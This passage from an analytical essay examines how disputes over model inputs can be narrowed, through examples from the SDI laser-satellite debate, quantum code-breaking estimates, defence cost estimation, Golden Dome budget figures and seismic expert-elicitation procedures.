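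Two inputs mattered a great deal. Suppose a supporter assumes instant retargeting and missiles that burn for 180 seconds, while a critic assumes a one-second retarget time and missiles that burn for 80. At 1,000 km, the model gives these fleets:

| | Missiles burn for 180 seconds | Missiles burn for 80 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Instant retargeting | 108 | 306 |
| One-second retarget time | 192 | 588 |

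The two estimates differ by 480 satellites. To find out how much of this comes from retargeting, the supporter can change that input first. The fleet grows from 108 to 192, so retargeting accounts for 84 satellites. Changing the burn time then increases the fleet to 588, which accounts for the other 396.

But the critic can change the burn time first. That increases the fleet from 108 to 306 satellites, a difference of 198, and slower retargeting then increases it to 588, a difference of 282. Both 84 and 282 are valid figures for the number of satellites added by slower retargeting, because the number depends on which input is changed first.

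This happens because the inputs multiply each other's effects. The faster missiles leave the defence 50 seconds to shoot instead of 150, so it needs about three times as many lasers. Slower retargeting nearly doubles the fleet, whatever its size, so it adds more satellites to a fleet of 306 than to one of 108.

A fair way to divide the gap is to average each input's contribution over the possible orders. Retargeting accounts for (84 + 282) / 2 = 183 satellites and burn time for (396 + 198) / 2 = 297, for a total of 480. Three inputs have six possible orders and five have 120, which a computer can handle easily if the model runs quickly. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value and use it to divide a team's winnings when each member's contribution depends on who has already joined.

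When inputs multiply, it may be simpler to report each change as a factor. Slower retargeting multiplies the fleet by 1.78 or 1.92, depending on which input is changed first, and faster-burning missiles multiply it by 3.06 or 2.83. The supporter and the critic could agree on "nearly two" and "about three" without averaging the results from the two orders.

The averages help explain a gap, but they can mislead people about what to do next. Instant retargeting would save 183 satellites on average, but it would save 282 if the Soviet Union were certain to build the faster missiles and only 84 if it were certain not to.

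How much an input matters also depends on the rest of the design. The Office of Technology Assessment tried a hypothetical laser about 900 times as bright, which could destroy a missile 4,000 km away in 8 thousandths of a second. At 1,000 km, the fleet fell to 10 satellites if retargeting was instant, but rose to 25 if it took a quarter of a second. Making that laser even brighter would have achieved very little.

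### Does doubling the missiles double the satellites?

The two sides also disagreed about how much the satellite fleet would have to grow if the Soviet Union built more missiles. Carter said it would grow in direct proportion to the number of missiles, so twice as many missiles would require twice as many satellites. Jastrow, relying on Canavan's work at Los Alamos, said it would grow with the square root of that number, so the Soviet Union would have to build four times as many missiles to make the United States double its fleet. Since a satellite would cost far more than a missile, the growth rate could determine which country ran out of money first.

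The square-root rule comes from a model in which missiles are spread evenly over an enormous area and satellites pass just above them, each responsible for the missiles nearest to it. If the number of satellites doubles, each one has half as many missiles to destroy and is closer to them. The average squared distance falls by half, and so does the time per shot. Each laser finishes in a quarter of the time, so the doubled fleet could destroy four times as many missiles in the original time.

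The rule depends on shots getting shorter as the fleet grows. But a satellite 1,000 km up can never be closer than 1,000 km to a missile near the ground, however large the fleet is. Retargeting takes as long with a large fleet as with a small one. And if all the missiles are in one place, adding satellites puts more lasers within range but does not make the average shot much shorter. In each of these cases, the fleet has to grow roughly in proportion to the number of missiles.

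Cunningham's model, as run by the Office of Technology Assessment, shows where each rule works:

| Altitude and retarget time | 1,404 missiles | 2,808 missiles | Square-root rule predicts | Direct proportion predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 km, instant | 80 | 120 | 113 | 160 |
| 1,000 km, instant | 108 | 204 | 153 | 216 |
| 1,000 km, one second | 192 | 384 | 272 | 384 |

Jastrow's square-root rule is close at 300 km with instant retargeting. Carter's rule is close at 1,000 km, and exact there with a one-second retarget time. Jastrow had supported his rule with an earlier Livermore result in which doubling the missiles raised the fleet from 60 satellites to 90, but those satellites were also at 300 km, about the lowest altitude at which they could stay up for long. The Office of Technology Assessment thought satellites might need to be at 1,000 km or higher to survive an attack, so the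 United States would have had good reason not to build the low-altitude fleet for which Jastrow's rule worked best.

Both sides continued to claim they were right. Worden wrote in 1986 that Garwin had verified the square-root rule, while Garwin wrote that it did not hold under any relevant conditions. Canavan and Hammond, one of whom directed the Strategic Defense Initiative's work on beam weapons, eventually concluded that neither rule was "completely appropriate" for the actual Soviet missile fields. For bright lasers with a retarget time of 0.1 seconds, the number of satellites needed grew as the number of missiles raised to a power of about 0.7 or 0.8, compared with 0.5 under the square-root rule and 1 under direct proportion. Doubling the missiles would require 62 to 74 percent more satellites. For much dimmer lasers facing a large attack, the growth was almost proportional.

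All these results assume that the new missiles go where the old ones are. The Office of Technology Assessment expected that the fleet would usually have to more than double if the Soviet Union put all the new missiles at a single site.

### Break-even values

Garwin's later work assumed a retarget time of 3 seconds. Jastrow objected that the programme was aiming for 0.1 seconds and described a new kind of mirror coating that might steer the beam electronically, without turning the mirror. But nobody had achieved 0.1 seconds. In Cunningham's model, with satellites at 1,000 km and slow-burning missiles, the fleet is 117 satellites at 0.1 seconds and 336 at 3 seconds.

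Suppose the United States can afford 150 satellites. The model gives 117 at 0.1 seconds and 192 at 1 second, so it gives 150 at about half a second. As with the clinic's drones, the two sides need to agree only on whether the true time is above or below that, which engineers could test with a mirror on the ground.

A break-even value holds only while the other inputs stay the same. If Soviet missiles burned for 80 seconds, the fleet would need 306 satellites even with instant retargeting, and no improvement in the mirror could bring it within the budget. Before anyone pays to test one input, it is worth checking whether the result could change the decision under the other side's remaining assumptions.

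The argument over cost was more complicated. Bethe, Garwin and their colleagues imagined that the Soviet Union responded to the defence by building 3,000 small, fast-burning missiles close together, each with three warheads. They started from a Livermore result that they took to be Jastrow's favourite, 120 satellites for 1,400 missiles in one place with 150 seconds to shoot. The new missiles would allow only 40 seconds, so the fleet would need

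120 × (3,000 / 1,400) × (150 / 40) = 964 satellites

At Jastrow's own price of a billion dollars each, these would cost nearly a trillion dollars. The missiles would cost the Soviet Union about $50 billion.

Jastrow accepted the starting point but changed two inputs. He assumed that the missiles were spread across the Soviet Union, which he said would cut the fleet to about a third, and that they burned for 180 seconds. These changes reduced the fleet to 88. He also estimated from the price of the American MX missile that the missiles would cost between $400 billion and $1 trillion.

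Both sides were now using the same Livermore calculation, and anyone could see which inputs separated the estimates of 964 and 88. One step could still be checked. In Cunningham's model, gathering the missiles in one place increases the fleet by only about two-thirds, so spreading them out would not cut it to a third. Correcting for this raises Jastrow's estimate from 88 to roughly 155.

He also based his satellite count on slow-burning missiles but the upper end of his price range on fast-burning ones. A reference case prevents this mistake by requiring the same missiles on both sides of the comparison. His conclusion did not depend on the mistake, since the lower end of his range was close to the price of ordinary MX warheads.

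A break-even calculation shows what the two sides should have investigated first. The 3,000 missiles carry 9,000 warheads. If the defence needs 964 satellites at a billion dollars each, the Soviet Union spends less than the United States as long as each warhead, including its share of the missile, costs less than $107 million. The break-even price falls to about $17 million with 155 satellites and about $10 million with 88.

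| | Soviet cost of $5.6 million per warhead (Bethe and colleagues) | Soviet cost of $40 million to $100 million per warhead (Jastrow) |
|---|---|---|
| 964 satellites | Missiles are cheaper | Missiles are cheaper |
| 88 satellites | Missiles are cheaper | Satellites are cheaper |

Jastrow's case failed if his critics were right about either the number of satellites or the price of the missiles. If a warhead cost $5.6 million, the Soviet Union could add warheads for less than the defence would spend to counter them, even with Jastrow's 88 satellites, and the long dispute over the size of the fleet would not have changed the result of this cost comparison.

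Garwin cited a contractor's estimate that 1,000 fast-burning missiles with one warhead each would cost $11.1 billion. The contractor thought putting three warheads on each missile might save about a third, bringing the price to around $7 million per warhead. The estimate left out silos and crews, and it was for American missiles, so it doesn't prove that the critics were right. But it is below the break-even price for either version of Jastrow's fleet, and a few weeks' work on missile costs might have been more useful than another year of arguing about orbits. The satellites' price of a billion dollars was only a round number that both sides had agreed to use.

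### The inputs that still divided them

After the physicists corrected the geometry and arithmetic, much of the remaining disagreement depended on where Soviet planners would put their missiles and how fast-burning they would make them. Jastrow argued that the planners would not put the missiles in one place, because the warheads would reach their American targets at different times and spoil a surprise attack. The Office of Technology Assessment acknowledged this drawback but found that an area the size of Ohio counts as one place for the calculation, so the missiles would not have to be close enough together to be easy targets.

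Jastrow also argued that the Soviet Union could not have missiles that burned out in 50 seconds until the next century. Bethe and his colleagues had already cited an American interceptor of 1974 as proof that the technology for fast-burning missiles existed. Neither point shows what Soviet engineers would have done with 15 or 20 years' warning of an American defence. Garwin thought 3,000 single-warhead, fast-burning missiles in an Ohio-sized area were a more relevant threat than the existing one. By his figures, they would use up the capacity of 2,000 lasers with a retarget time of 3 seconds, or 1,000 with a retarget time of 0.1 seconds. Even the smaller fleet is more than ten times Jastrow's 88.

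The counts also left out attacks on the satellites themselves. A small bomb in orbit near each satellite could destroy it and would probably cost much less than the satellite. The United States could add guards or decoys, and the Soviet Union could respond to those. Quantifying this would have required a list of the measures each side would take, and each had good reason to keep its list secret.

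Bethe and his colleagues wrote that there was no right number of satellites. Jastrow replied that the particular problem they had set themselves did have a right answer, and that they had got it wrong. Both statements are true. Anyone with Cunningham's model could calculate the fleet needed for a stated laser and a stated attack, and 2,400 was much too high. But no model could determine what attack to expect. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that the defence would win if it could neutralise each new Soviet measure before the Soviet Union noticed that the measure had failed and prepared another, but it did not predict which side would be faster.

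## Deciding who supplies the contested inputs

The physicists who argued over laser satellites were left disagreeing about what a Soviet missile would cost and how fast it would burn. Once a dispute has narrowed to contested inputs like these, someone has to choose a value for each, and that choice may determine the answer.

### The candidates

The proponent of a system usually knows the most about it and gains the most from a favourable figure. A proponent's figure can also be accurate but cover less than the listener assumes. When Mike Griffin, then the Pentagon's head of research, said an interceptor layer in space would cost about $20 billion, the Union of Concerned Scientists' *No, Space-Based Missile Defense Will Not Cost Only $20 Billion* pointed out that he had counted only the launches.

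Critics look hard for the facts that proponents overlook. In 1990, Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller proposed a fleet of small interceptor satellites and assumed that the Soviet SS-18 took 600 seconds to finish releasing its warheads. Garwin replied that other Soviet missiles were much faster and estimated that one of them, the SS-25, burned for 180 seconds. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) reports that Russia later turned the SS-25 into a commercial space rocket, whose published data gave a burn time of 186 seconds. But critics have little reason to look for errors that make a system seem worse than it is, such as the figure of 2,400 laser satellites that Garwin had helped produce.

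A customer spending its own money can lose from an error in either direction, which is a good reason to trust it. An island clinic, for example, suffers if it buys drones that don't work or turns down drones that would have worked. Defence ministries are less reliable, because the officers who want a weapon are spending taxpayers' money, and a low estimate helps them get the programme started.

An independent office has less to gain from any particular answer and can compare many projects, but it knows less about each project than the people building it.

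A regulator can also set a default, a value that everyone uses until somebody brings good evidence for another. When the US Environmental Protection Agency has only animal data on a chemical, it commonly takes the dose that did the animals no harm, divides it by ten because people may be more sensitive than animals, and divides it by ten again because some people are more sensitive than others. A harmless dose of 50 milligrams becomes a limit of 0.5 milligrams. A company that thinks this is too strict has the burden of proof, and can pay for a study. The default lets the regulator decide before the dispute is settled. The drawbacks are that ten is a rough figure and that a default can stay in use after better evidence is available.

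Finally, a research field can adopt a convention, which works like a permanent reference case. Everyone uses the same assumptions so that their results are comparable.

### Matching the input to the supplier

No single supplier suits every input, because different inputs go wrong for different reasons.

| Type of input | Example | Who should supply it | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured quantity | How often this model of drone has been ready to fly | Whoever holds the records, preferably ones kept for another purpose | The other side sees the raw data |
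| Forecast | The price of a satellite in ten years | Someone with no stake and a record of past forecasts | Start from how similar forecasts turned out |
| Opponent's behaviour | How fast an enemy's next missile will burn | A team whose job is to defeat the system on the opponent's budget | Use a range, including the opponent's best affordable response |
| Value choice | How many days a year the clinic may go without blood | The people who bear the consequences, or their representatives | Publish the choice before anyone gives an estimate |

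The Russian rocket data are an example of the first type. Engineers published them to sell launches, so the engineers had no reason to help either side of an American argument about missile defence. Stein and colleagues used similar data from a rocket based on the SS-18 to calculate that the missile burns for 245 to 264 seconds. Allowing another 100 seconds for it to release most of its warheads gives 345 to 364 seconds, compared with the 600 that Canavan and Teller assumed. If the defence needs 30 seconds to react, this correction alone makes the required fleet about three times as large.

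Forecasts are harder because there is nothing to look up, but a panel of experts can supply them if someone combines their judgements carefully. A forecast of an opponent's behaviour needs separate treatment because the opponent will react to the system, and past data cannot show that reaction.

Engineers often make value choices without noticing. If Weber enters 98 percent as the clinic's requirement because drone companies normally use that figure, he has decided how often patients may go without blood. AI developers mostly supply all four types of input for their own models, including how much risk is acceptable.

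### A convention for quantum computers

RSA-2048 is a common form of encryption that relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime factors of a 617-digit number. A large enough quantum computer could find them. To judge how far off such a machine is, researchers estimate how many qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits, it would need. The estimate depends heavily on how often errors occur in the qubits and how quickly the machine can correct them.

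Hardware makers disagree about what they will achieve, but many researchers use the same assumptions. In 2019, Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that a machine with 20 million qubits could break RSA-2048 in 8 hours. They assumed a flat grid on which each qubit interacts only with its neighbours, one error in every 1,000 operations, a microsecond for each round of error checking, and ten microseconds for the control system to react. In 2025, Gidney, a researcher at Google, kept all four assumptions and lowered the estimate to fewer than one million qubits running for less than a week.

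Better hardware therefore cannot explain any of the twentyfold fall. Gidney used a more efficient method of arithmetic, which other researchers had devised the year before and which tolerates small errors in the result. He also packed idle qubits more densely and reduced the resources needed to prepare the special quantum states that the calculation uses up.

The running time also changed, which complicates the comparison. Twenty million qubits for 8 hours is 160 million qubit-hours, and one million qubits for a week is 168 million, so the new design may save very little by that measure. However, running the 2019 design more slowly would not have reduced it to one million qubits. It had to hold about 6,000 error-corrected qubits at once, each made from more than 1,000 physical ones, so it would always have needed several million.

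A convention can also favour one kind of machine. A microsecond per round suits superconducting circuits, which Google builds. Machines that use individual atoms as qubits have typically been about a thousand times slower, and at that speed a week's calculation would take 19 years. The convention also doesn't establish when RSA-2048 will be broken. That requires a forecast of hardware progress, which reintroduces the disagreement.

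In February 2026, the start-up Iceberg Quantum published a design that needs fewer than 100,000 qubits. It kept the usual error rate and timings but allowed connections between distant qubits, which are harder to build. Part of this further tenfold reduction therefore comes from assuming a more capable machine. Only the earlier reduction, from 20 million qubits to one million, held the hardware constant, so a graph of all three estimates would wrongly suggest steady progress in algorithms.

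### Independent estimates and corrections for optimism

The US Department of Defense has employed independent cost estimators since 1972. In the 1980s, Congress began requiring an independent estimate before a major weapon programme could enter full development or production. Since 2009, the office of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation, which does not answer to the officials who run the programmes, has been responsible for these estimates.

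The programme office writes a description of the system, including its weight, technology, schedule and number of units. The estimators then price that description using the costs of earlier programmes, which contractors have to report. If the designers expect a satellite to take half the usual labour, the estimators look up how much labour previous satellites took. They compare their total with the programme office's and explain the differences to the official who decides whether to go ahead. That official has to consider the independent estimate but may choose the lower of the two.

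Even with good records, the estimators have to make forecasts. Units get cheaper to make as a factory gains experience, and estimators usually assume that the cost of a unit falls by a fixed percentage each time total output doubles. If that percentage is 10, the 7,800th satellite costs about 26 percent as much as the first, compared with about 12 percent if it is 15. Both rates are plausible, but the lower rate gives a cost about twice as high.

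Independent cost estimates have been better than the proponents' own but still not good. In 2006, Mark Arena and colleagues at the RAND Corporation found that the costs of completed weapon programmes had grown by an average of 46 percent from the start of full development, after adjusting for inflation and changes in quantity. In 2008, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that independent estimates had generally been closer to the final cost than the armed services' estimates but had also been too low. It had already reported that officials in charge of military space programmes did not always rely on the independent estimates.

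Funding pressure seems to affect cost growth more than procedure does. David McNicol and Linda Wu of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, found in 2014 that costs grew much more in programmes approved when budgets were tight. Changes in the approval process made little difference by comparison. This pattern is consistent with proponents choosing more optimistic inputs when they have to compete harder for money.

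The British Treasury takes a simpler approach. It assumes that the proponent is too optimistic and adds a percentage to the estimate. In 2002 the consulting firm Mott MacDonald reviewed 50 large public projects for the Treasury and found that capital costs exceeded estimates by an average of 47 percent. The Treasury used the results to set a range of corrections for each kind of project, such as 2 to 24 percent for an ordinary building and 10 to 200 percent for developing new equipment.

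Promoters start at the top of the range and can work down by showing that they have dealt with the usual causes of overruns, such as a vague specification. An equipment project estimated at £100 million therefore starts at £300 million, a correction of 200 percent. If the promoter shows that it has dealt with half the problem, the correction falls to 100 percent and the estimate to £200 million.

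In 2004, Bent Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI produced a method for transport projects that separates the forecast from the value choice. Past rail projects suggested that adding 40 percent to the cost estimate gives an even chance of staying within budget, and adding 57 percent cuts the chance of an overrun to one in five. Statisticians can supply both percentages, but a minister has to decide how much risk of an overrun to accept.

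Some evidence suggests that this works. Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke (2016) compared several forecasting methods on real projects and found that forecasts based on the outcomes of similar past projects were the most accurate for both cost and time. But in 2013, ten years after the Treasury introduced its corrections, Britain's National Audit Office described over-optimism as a persistent problem in government projects. Promoters who know that a correction is coming can lower their first figure, or claim to have dealt with more of the risks than they have. The method also needs similar past projects, which makes it hard to apply to a fleet of armed satellites, since nobody has built one.

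### What Golden Dome would cost

In January 2025, President Trump ordered a shield against every kind of missile attack, now called Golden Dome. The most disputed part is a fleet of satellites carrying small interceptors, which would ram enemy missiles while their rockets were still burning. El Cronista's *Golden Dome’s first mission by 2028* reports that General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, estimates its total cost at about $185 billion through 2035. That was still the announced budget in December 2026.

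The Congressional Budget Office, which does nonpartisan budget analysis for Congress, estimates in *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) that carrying out the president's order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Todd Harrison's *Golden Dome is a Trillion Dollar Gambit* (2025), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, prices six possible designs at between $252 billion and $3.6 trillion.

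| Estimate | Cost | Period | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | $185 billion | Through 2035 | A design that is mostly classified |
| Congressional Budget Office | $1.2 trillion | 20 years | Several layers, including satellites able to engage ten long-range missiles at once |
| Congressional Budget Office, without space interceptors | $448 billion | 20 years | The other layers |
| Harrison, cheapest | $252 billion | 20 years | Defence against drones, cruise missiles and aircraft |
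| Harrison, fastest to build | $471 billion | 20 years | Mostly existing systems, with a few space interceptors |
| Harrison, most ambitious | $3.6 trillion | 20 years | Defence against hundreds of missiles of all kinds |

Part of the gap comes from the period covered. Harrison's fastest design stays within $175 billion for its first five years and costs $471 billion over 20 years. A general could therefore quote $175 billion and a critic $471 billion for the same system, and both would be right.

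The satellites account for $743 billion of the Congressional Budget Office's total, because the fleet has to be so large. Stein and colleagues calculate the number of satellites needed from how far an interceptor can fly before a missile stops burning. In one of their scenarios, North Korea launches four missiles that burn for 100 seconds. The defence takes 30 seconds to detect them and fire, which leaves 70 seconds. An interceptor flying at 4 km per second can travel 280 km in that time, so it covers a circle of about 246,000 square kilometres. But the satellites keep moving, so to protect against launches from North Korea they have to be spread over everything between 42.9 degrees north and south, about 347 million square kilometres. Only one satellite in 1,410 is close enough at any moment, so the defence needs about 5,600 satellites to get one shot at each of the four missiles.

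The analysts' estimates of how many interceptors are needed per missile are closer than their totals suggest. Harrison estimates that the defence needs roughly 1,000 interceptors in orbit for each missile launched at once. The Congressional Budget Office's fleet of 7,800 comes to 780 for each of ten missiles, with two shots at each. The Arms Control Association cites a 2025 American Physical Society study in which stopping one solid-fuelled missile takes 1,600. These figures differ by about a factor of two, while the number of missiles to stop ranges from one to hundreds.

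TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* quotes enough of the Congressional Budget Office's calculation for a reader to change its inputs one at a time. The office expects the system to need about 30,000 satellites over 20 years, because drag from the thin upper atmosphere brings each one down after about five years. It estimates an average cost of $22 million per satellite. The rough effects of changing each input are as follows.

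| Input | Congressional Budget Office | Alternative | Effect on the 20-year cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles launched at once | 10 | 20 | Adds about $740 billion |
| Satellite lifetime | 5 years | 10 years | Saves about $330 billion |
| Price per satellite | $22 million | $12 million | Saves about $300 billion |
| Launch price per kilogram | $500 | $4,200 | Adds up to about $275 billion |

The Congressional Budget Office chose ten missiles itself. Senator Jeff Merkley, the senior Democrat on the Senate Budget Committee, had asked for the estimate, and his request, *Merkley Letter to CBO on Golden Dome Cost*, described the programme as aimed at the nuclear forces of Russia and China. Ten missiles is a much smaller attack, of the kind North Korea might launch, and the office acknowledged that Russia or China could overwhelm its design. An opponent of the programme who wanted a frightening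 cost estimate could have asked for 100 missiles. How large an attack the country should pay to stop is a value choice, and neither budget analysts nor missile engineers have any special authority to make it.

The five-year lifetime is the least controversial of these inputs. Starlink's communication satellites fly at similar heights and last about as long. Refuelling in orbit might extend the lifetime, but Stein and colleagues doubt it makes sense for thousands of interchangeable satellites, because their other parts would still fail.

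The price is much less certain. In 2025, the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton proposed a fleet of 2,000 interceptors for about $25 billion, or nearly $12 million each excluding launch costs. Stein and colleagues, who oppose the idea, used $1.3 million, an inflation-adjusted figure from a 1991 plan, to give the defence every advantage. At that price, 30,000 satellites would cost $39 billion. They think the true figure would be far higher, because the Navy pays $27 million to $30 million for a ship-launched interceptor. Conceding this input made their argument harder to dismiss, because anyone who called the price unfair would have to argue for a higher one.

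Launch costs used to get most of the attention. In 2025, the Congressional Budget Office found that cheaper rockets had cut older estimates for space interceptors by 30 to 40 percent (Breaking Defense, *Golden Dome's need for more SBIs may moot savings from lower launch*, 2025). In the office's 2026 estimate, launches make up less than 5 percent of the cost of the space layer, and it says even cheaper launches would make little difference. That is true, but the estimate assumes a launch price of $500 per kilogram, which is a forecast for rockets still in development. SpaceX currently charges about $4,200 per kilogram on its Falcon 9. If that price lasted, launches could cost more than $300 billion, compared with at most $37 billion in the estimate.

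The launch price also affects how much the dispute over mass matters. A writer in Aerospace America argued that engineers can now build an interceptor of about 80 kg and criticised Harrison for citing a 2004 figure of 900 kg. At $500 per kilogram, the difference adds $410,000 to the launch cost of a $22 million satellite. At $4,200, it adds $3.4 million. If the two sides agreed that launches would be cheap, they could leave the mass unsettled, unless a heavier interceptor also costs much more to build.

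Stein and colleagues suspect that the Congressional Budget Office made one other generous assumption, that the defence would fire within about 15 seconds of a launch. In the North Korean example, shortening the delay from 30 seconds to 15 cuts the fleet from 5,600 to about 3,800, and lengthening it to 45 raises the fleet to about 9,100. But 15 seconds leaves no real time for a person to decide, so the system might shoot at a peaceful space launch. Anyone who chooses 15 seconds to save money is also deciding that the system may fire without human approval.

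### When the office depends on the proponent

Nobody outside the Pentagon can run the same exercise on the $185 billion estimate, because its inputs are secret. David Mosher, who leads the Congressional Budget Office's work on national security, said in August that the programme office had repeatedly refused to brief his staff, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon rebuffed repeated requests for Golden Dome brief* (2026). The next day, Guetlein called the high estimates false and said that most of them took equipment the military uses overseas and multiplied it by the size of the United States. Mosher agreed that his staff had used existing systems such as Patriot batteries, but said they were pricing the president's order, and that knowing the Pentagon's plan would not have changed that estimate. Federal News Network's *Golden Dome cost estimate draws Pentagon pushback* (2026) reports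 both men's remarks.

Guetlein may have a point, since new technology could be cheaper. He has also said that he won't put the space interceptors into production if they are unaffordable, in which case the fair comparison is with $448 billion. But a proponent who withholds the inputs and then criticises an outsider for using different ones makes the criticism impossible to check. Bureaucracy Times' *A Missile Shield for All Americans, Subject to Classification* (2026) reports that the first briefing took place on 25 September, four months after the estimate appeared, and that an official still needed more time to say what the $185 billion included.

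Access only partly solves the problem. The Pentagon's independent estimators see classified plans, but they price the system that the programme office describes. If the description leaves out half the ground stations, the estimate probably will too.

One remedy is to attach consequences to withholding data. The 1974 law that created the Congressional Budget Office requires government departments to give it the material it needs, unless disclosure would break the law, but the office can't issue a subpoena. Congress, however, can withhold money. The administration wanted another $18 billion for Golden Dome in the 2027 budget, and Congress could hold back part of that until the estimators had received the data. It could also set default values in advance, to apply wherever the programme office provides none. The defaults would have to be cautious enough that the office would benefit from disclosing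 its data, but still plausible, or the proponent could fairly complain that the estimate was a punishment.

Another remedy is to get the data from someone else. Rocket brochures and the Navy's purchase prices have already served this purpose, and competition between suppliers can produce more data. In April 2026, the Space Force signed contracts with 12 companies for prototype interceptors, and it has been dropping companies that perform badly. Adevărul's *De ce scutul antirachetă „Golden Dome” al lui Trump riscă să aibă*, a Romanian report based on Bloomberg's reporting, lists Booz Allen Hamilton among the companies cut from part of the competition. The cut doesn't prove that the company's price was too low, but the government now has results from several rival designs and needn't rely on one company's proposal. Those results will help outside estimators only if the Pentagon shares them.

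Publishing the model helps even when the inputs have to stay secret. *The spreadsheet behind the Golden Dome sticker shock* (Erwin, 2025) describes how Harrison put his calculations into an online simulator and invited critics to enter their own numbers. Guetlein's staff could run their classified inputs through it and publish only the total. Reviewers with security clearances could confirm that the staff had used the real inputs, and any remaining difference between that total and the official figure would have to come from the model.

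Some of the most useful information is not very sensitive. The Office of Rep. Beyer's *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on the Golden Dome Program* asks the Pentagon for its 20-year estimate and a list of the parts that would be in space. Analysts could then compare the official figure with other estimates for the same period and the same layers, and the Pentagon would not have to reveal which cities the shield protects.

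## Combining the judgement of experts who disagree

Some contested inputs have no published specification or purchase price, and nobody has measured them or soon will. Estimates of these have to come from experts, and when the experts disagree, someone has to combine their answers. *Expert elicitation* is a structured procedure for getting probabilities or ranges from experts. Earthquake specialists have thought hard about how to do it, because in the 1980s two teams used it on many of the same nuclear power plants and got very different answers.

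### Two studies of the same power plants

The owner of a nuclear plant needs to know how often the ground beneath the plant will shake hard enough to do damage. In coastal California, past earthquakes give a rough idea. East of the Rocky Mountains, large earthquakes are so rare that scientists don't understand their causes well, and much depends on judgement. Analysts ask experts where earthquakes might start, how often they happen and how far the shaking carries. The analysts then use the answers to calculate the annual probability that shaking at the plant will exceed a given level.

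The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory did this for 69 plant sites on behalf of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors. The Electric Power Research Institute, the electricity industry's research body, did it for most of the same sites. Both ranked the sites in roughly the same order of danger, but Livermore's probabilities were consistently higher.

A panel of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, illustrated the gap with three widely separated sites. At two of them, Livermore's median estimate was well above the industry's. Livermore's range of uncertainty was much wider. The two studies' mean estimates differed even more, often by orders of magnitude.

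Means can differ more than medians because a few high answers dominate an average. Suppose five experts put the yearly probability of damaging shaking at 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10 in 100,000. The median is 3 and the mean is 4.2. If the last expert says 500 instead of 10, the median is still 3, but the mean rises to 102.

Livermore's staff first looked for technical causes. In 1987 they reported that the two teams had set different minimum sizes for the earthquakes they counted and used different models of how shaking travels. Only Livermore had corrected for the ground at each site. These differences explained why the results disagreed, but not why competent scientists with much the same data had chosen such different inputs. Further work at Livermore traced those choices to the way the teams had questioned their experts. Once the staff allowed for that, the means differed only by small factors.

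A mistake in questioning can change the answer a great deal even if no expert changes their mind. Seismologists often calculate the number of earthquakes per year of at least magnitude *M* as

*N* = 10^(*a* − *bM*)

Here *a* describes how active a region is and *b* how quickly earthquakes become rarer as they get larger. Suppose an expert thinks that either *a* = 2.5 and *b* = 0.9, or *a* = 3.5 and *b* = 1.1. Both pairs give 0.01 earthquakes a year of magnitude 5 or more, or one every 100 years. But if the analyst asks about *a* and *b* separately and then mixes the answers freely, he or she gets two more combinations, one giving an earthquake every 10 years and the other giving one every 1,000 years. The average of all four is 0.03 a year, three times the rate the expert believes.

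In 1993, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Department of Energy and the Electric Power Research Institute set up the seven-member Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC). The sponsors first wanted it to reconcile the two studies, but it instead wrote a better procedure for future ones. Its final report, *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997), concluded that studies like these differed for procedural rather than technical reasons.

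Livermore's success in shrinking the gap is good evidence for this. The committee's wider review of past studies is weaker evidence, because the committee gave few details of how it drew its lessons, even after the National Research Council panel urged it to. Deciding whether to correct for the ground at a site is also a technical choice, so procedure probably explains most, but not all, of this gap.

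### Proponents, evaluators and an owner

The committee found several faults in earlier studies. Experts had too little time together to discover why they disagreed. Organisers sometimes asked the same person to argue for a theory and to judge between theories, without saying which role they wanted at the time. Sponsors chose the formula for combining the experts' answers before any expert had answered. So many people shared responsibility for the final number that some experts felt it had little to do with them.

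SSHAC's remedy starts by giving experts separate roles. A *proponent* argues for one theory. An *evaluator* considers all the defensible theories, including any of their own, and decides how much weight each deserves. A *resource expert* explains a set of data or a method. The same scientist can take different roles at different times, as long as everyone knows which one they are in.

Asking experts to weigh all the options can reveal more agreement than asking them to choose one. At one of the committee's workshops, the experts disagreed about which single model of ground shaking they would use. When the organisers asked them to divide weights among all the models, their answers were very similar.

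A *technical integrator*, either one person or a small team, turns the evidence into a probability distribution. The level of the study determines how much help the integrator gets. Budnitz and colleagues give the example of a bridge in south-eastern Illinois, where a geologist claims to have found signs that large earthquakes strike every 250 to 500 years.

| Level | What the integrator does | What this could mean for the bridge |
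|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the literature and weighs the theories | Reads the geologist's papers and earlier hazard studies |
| 2 | Also contacts proponents and resource experts | Calls the geologist to ask how certain the dates are |
| 3 | Also brings them together to debate | Has the geologist defend the claim in front of other specialists |
| 4 | Organises a panel of evaluators and combines their judgements | Has five evaluators hear the debate and each give a distribution |

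At Level 4 the integrator also has to run the panel, so the committee calls this person or team a *technical facilitator/integrator*. One project can use different levels for different questions. The bridge engineers might hold a Level 3 debate on the geologist's claim, because that claim could change the design, and settle everything else at Level 1.

The higher levels rely on workshops. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018), the first workshop covers the important issues and the available data, and the second covers rival models. At the third, the participants see preliminary results and how much each input affects them. An expert whose answers about *a* and *b* implied an earthquake every 10 years would have a chance to notice and object.

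The facilitator can also ask people to explain an argument back to the person who made it, even if they disagree with it. This is slow, but it catches disagreements that arise only because the two sides use a word differently.

Peer reviewers follow the study from the start. Reviewers who see only the final report can say that a workshop left out an important theory, but by then it is too late to invite the theory's proponent. The committee acknowledged that early involvement makes the reviewers somewhat less independent, since they may be judging a process they helped to shape.

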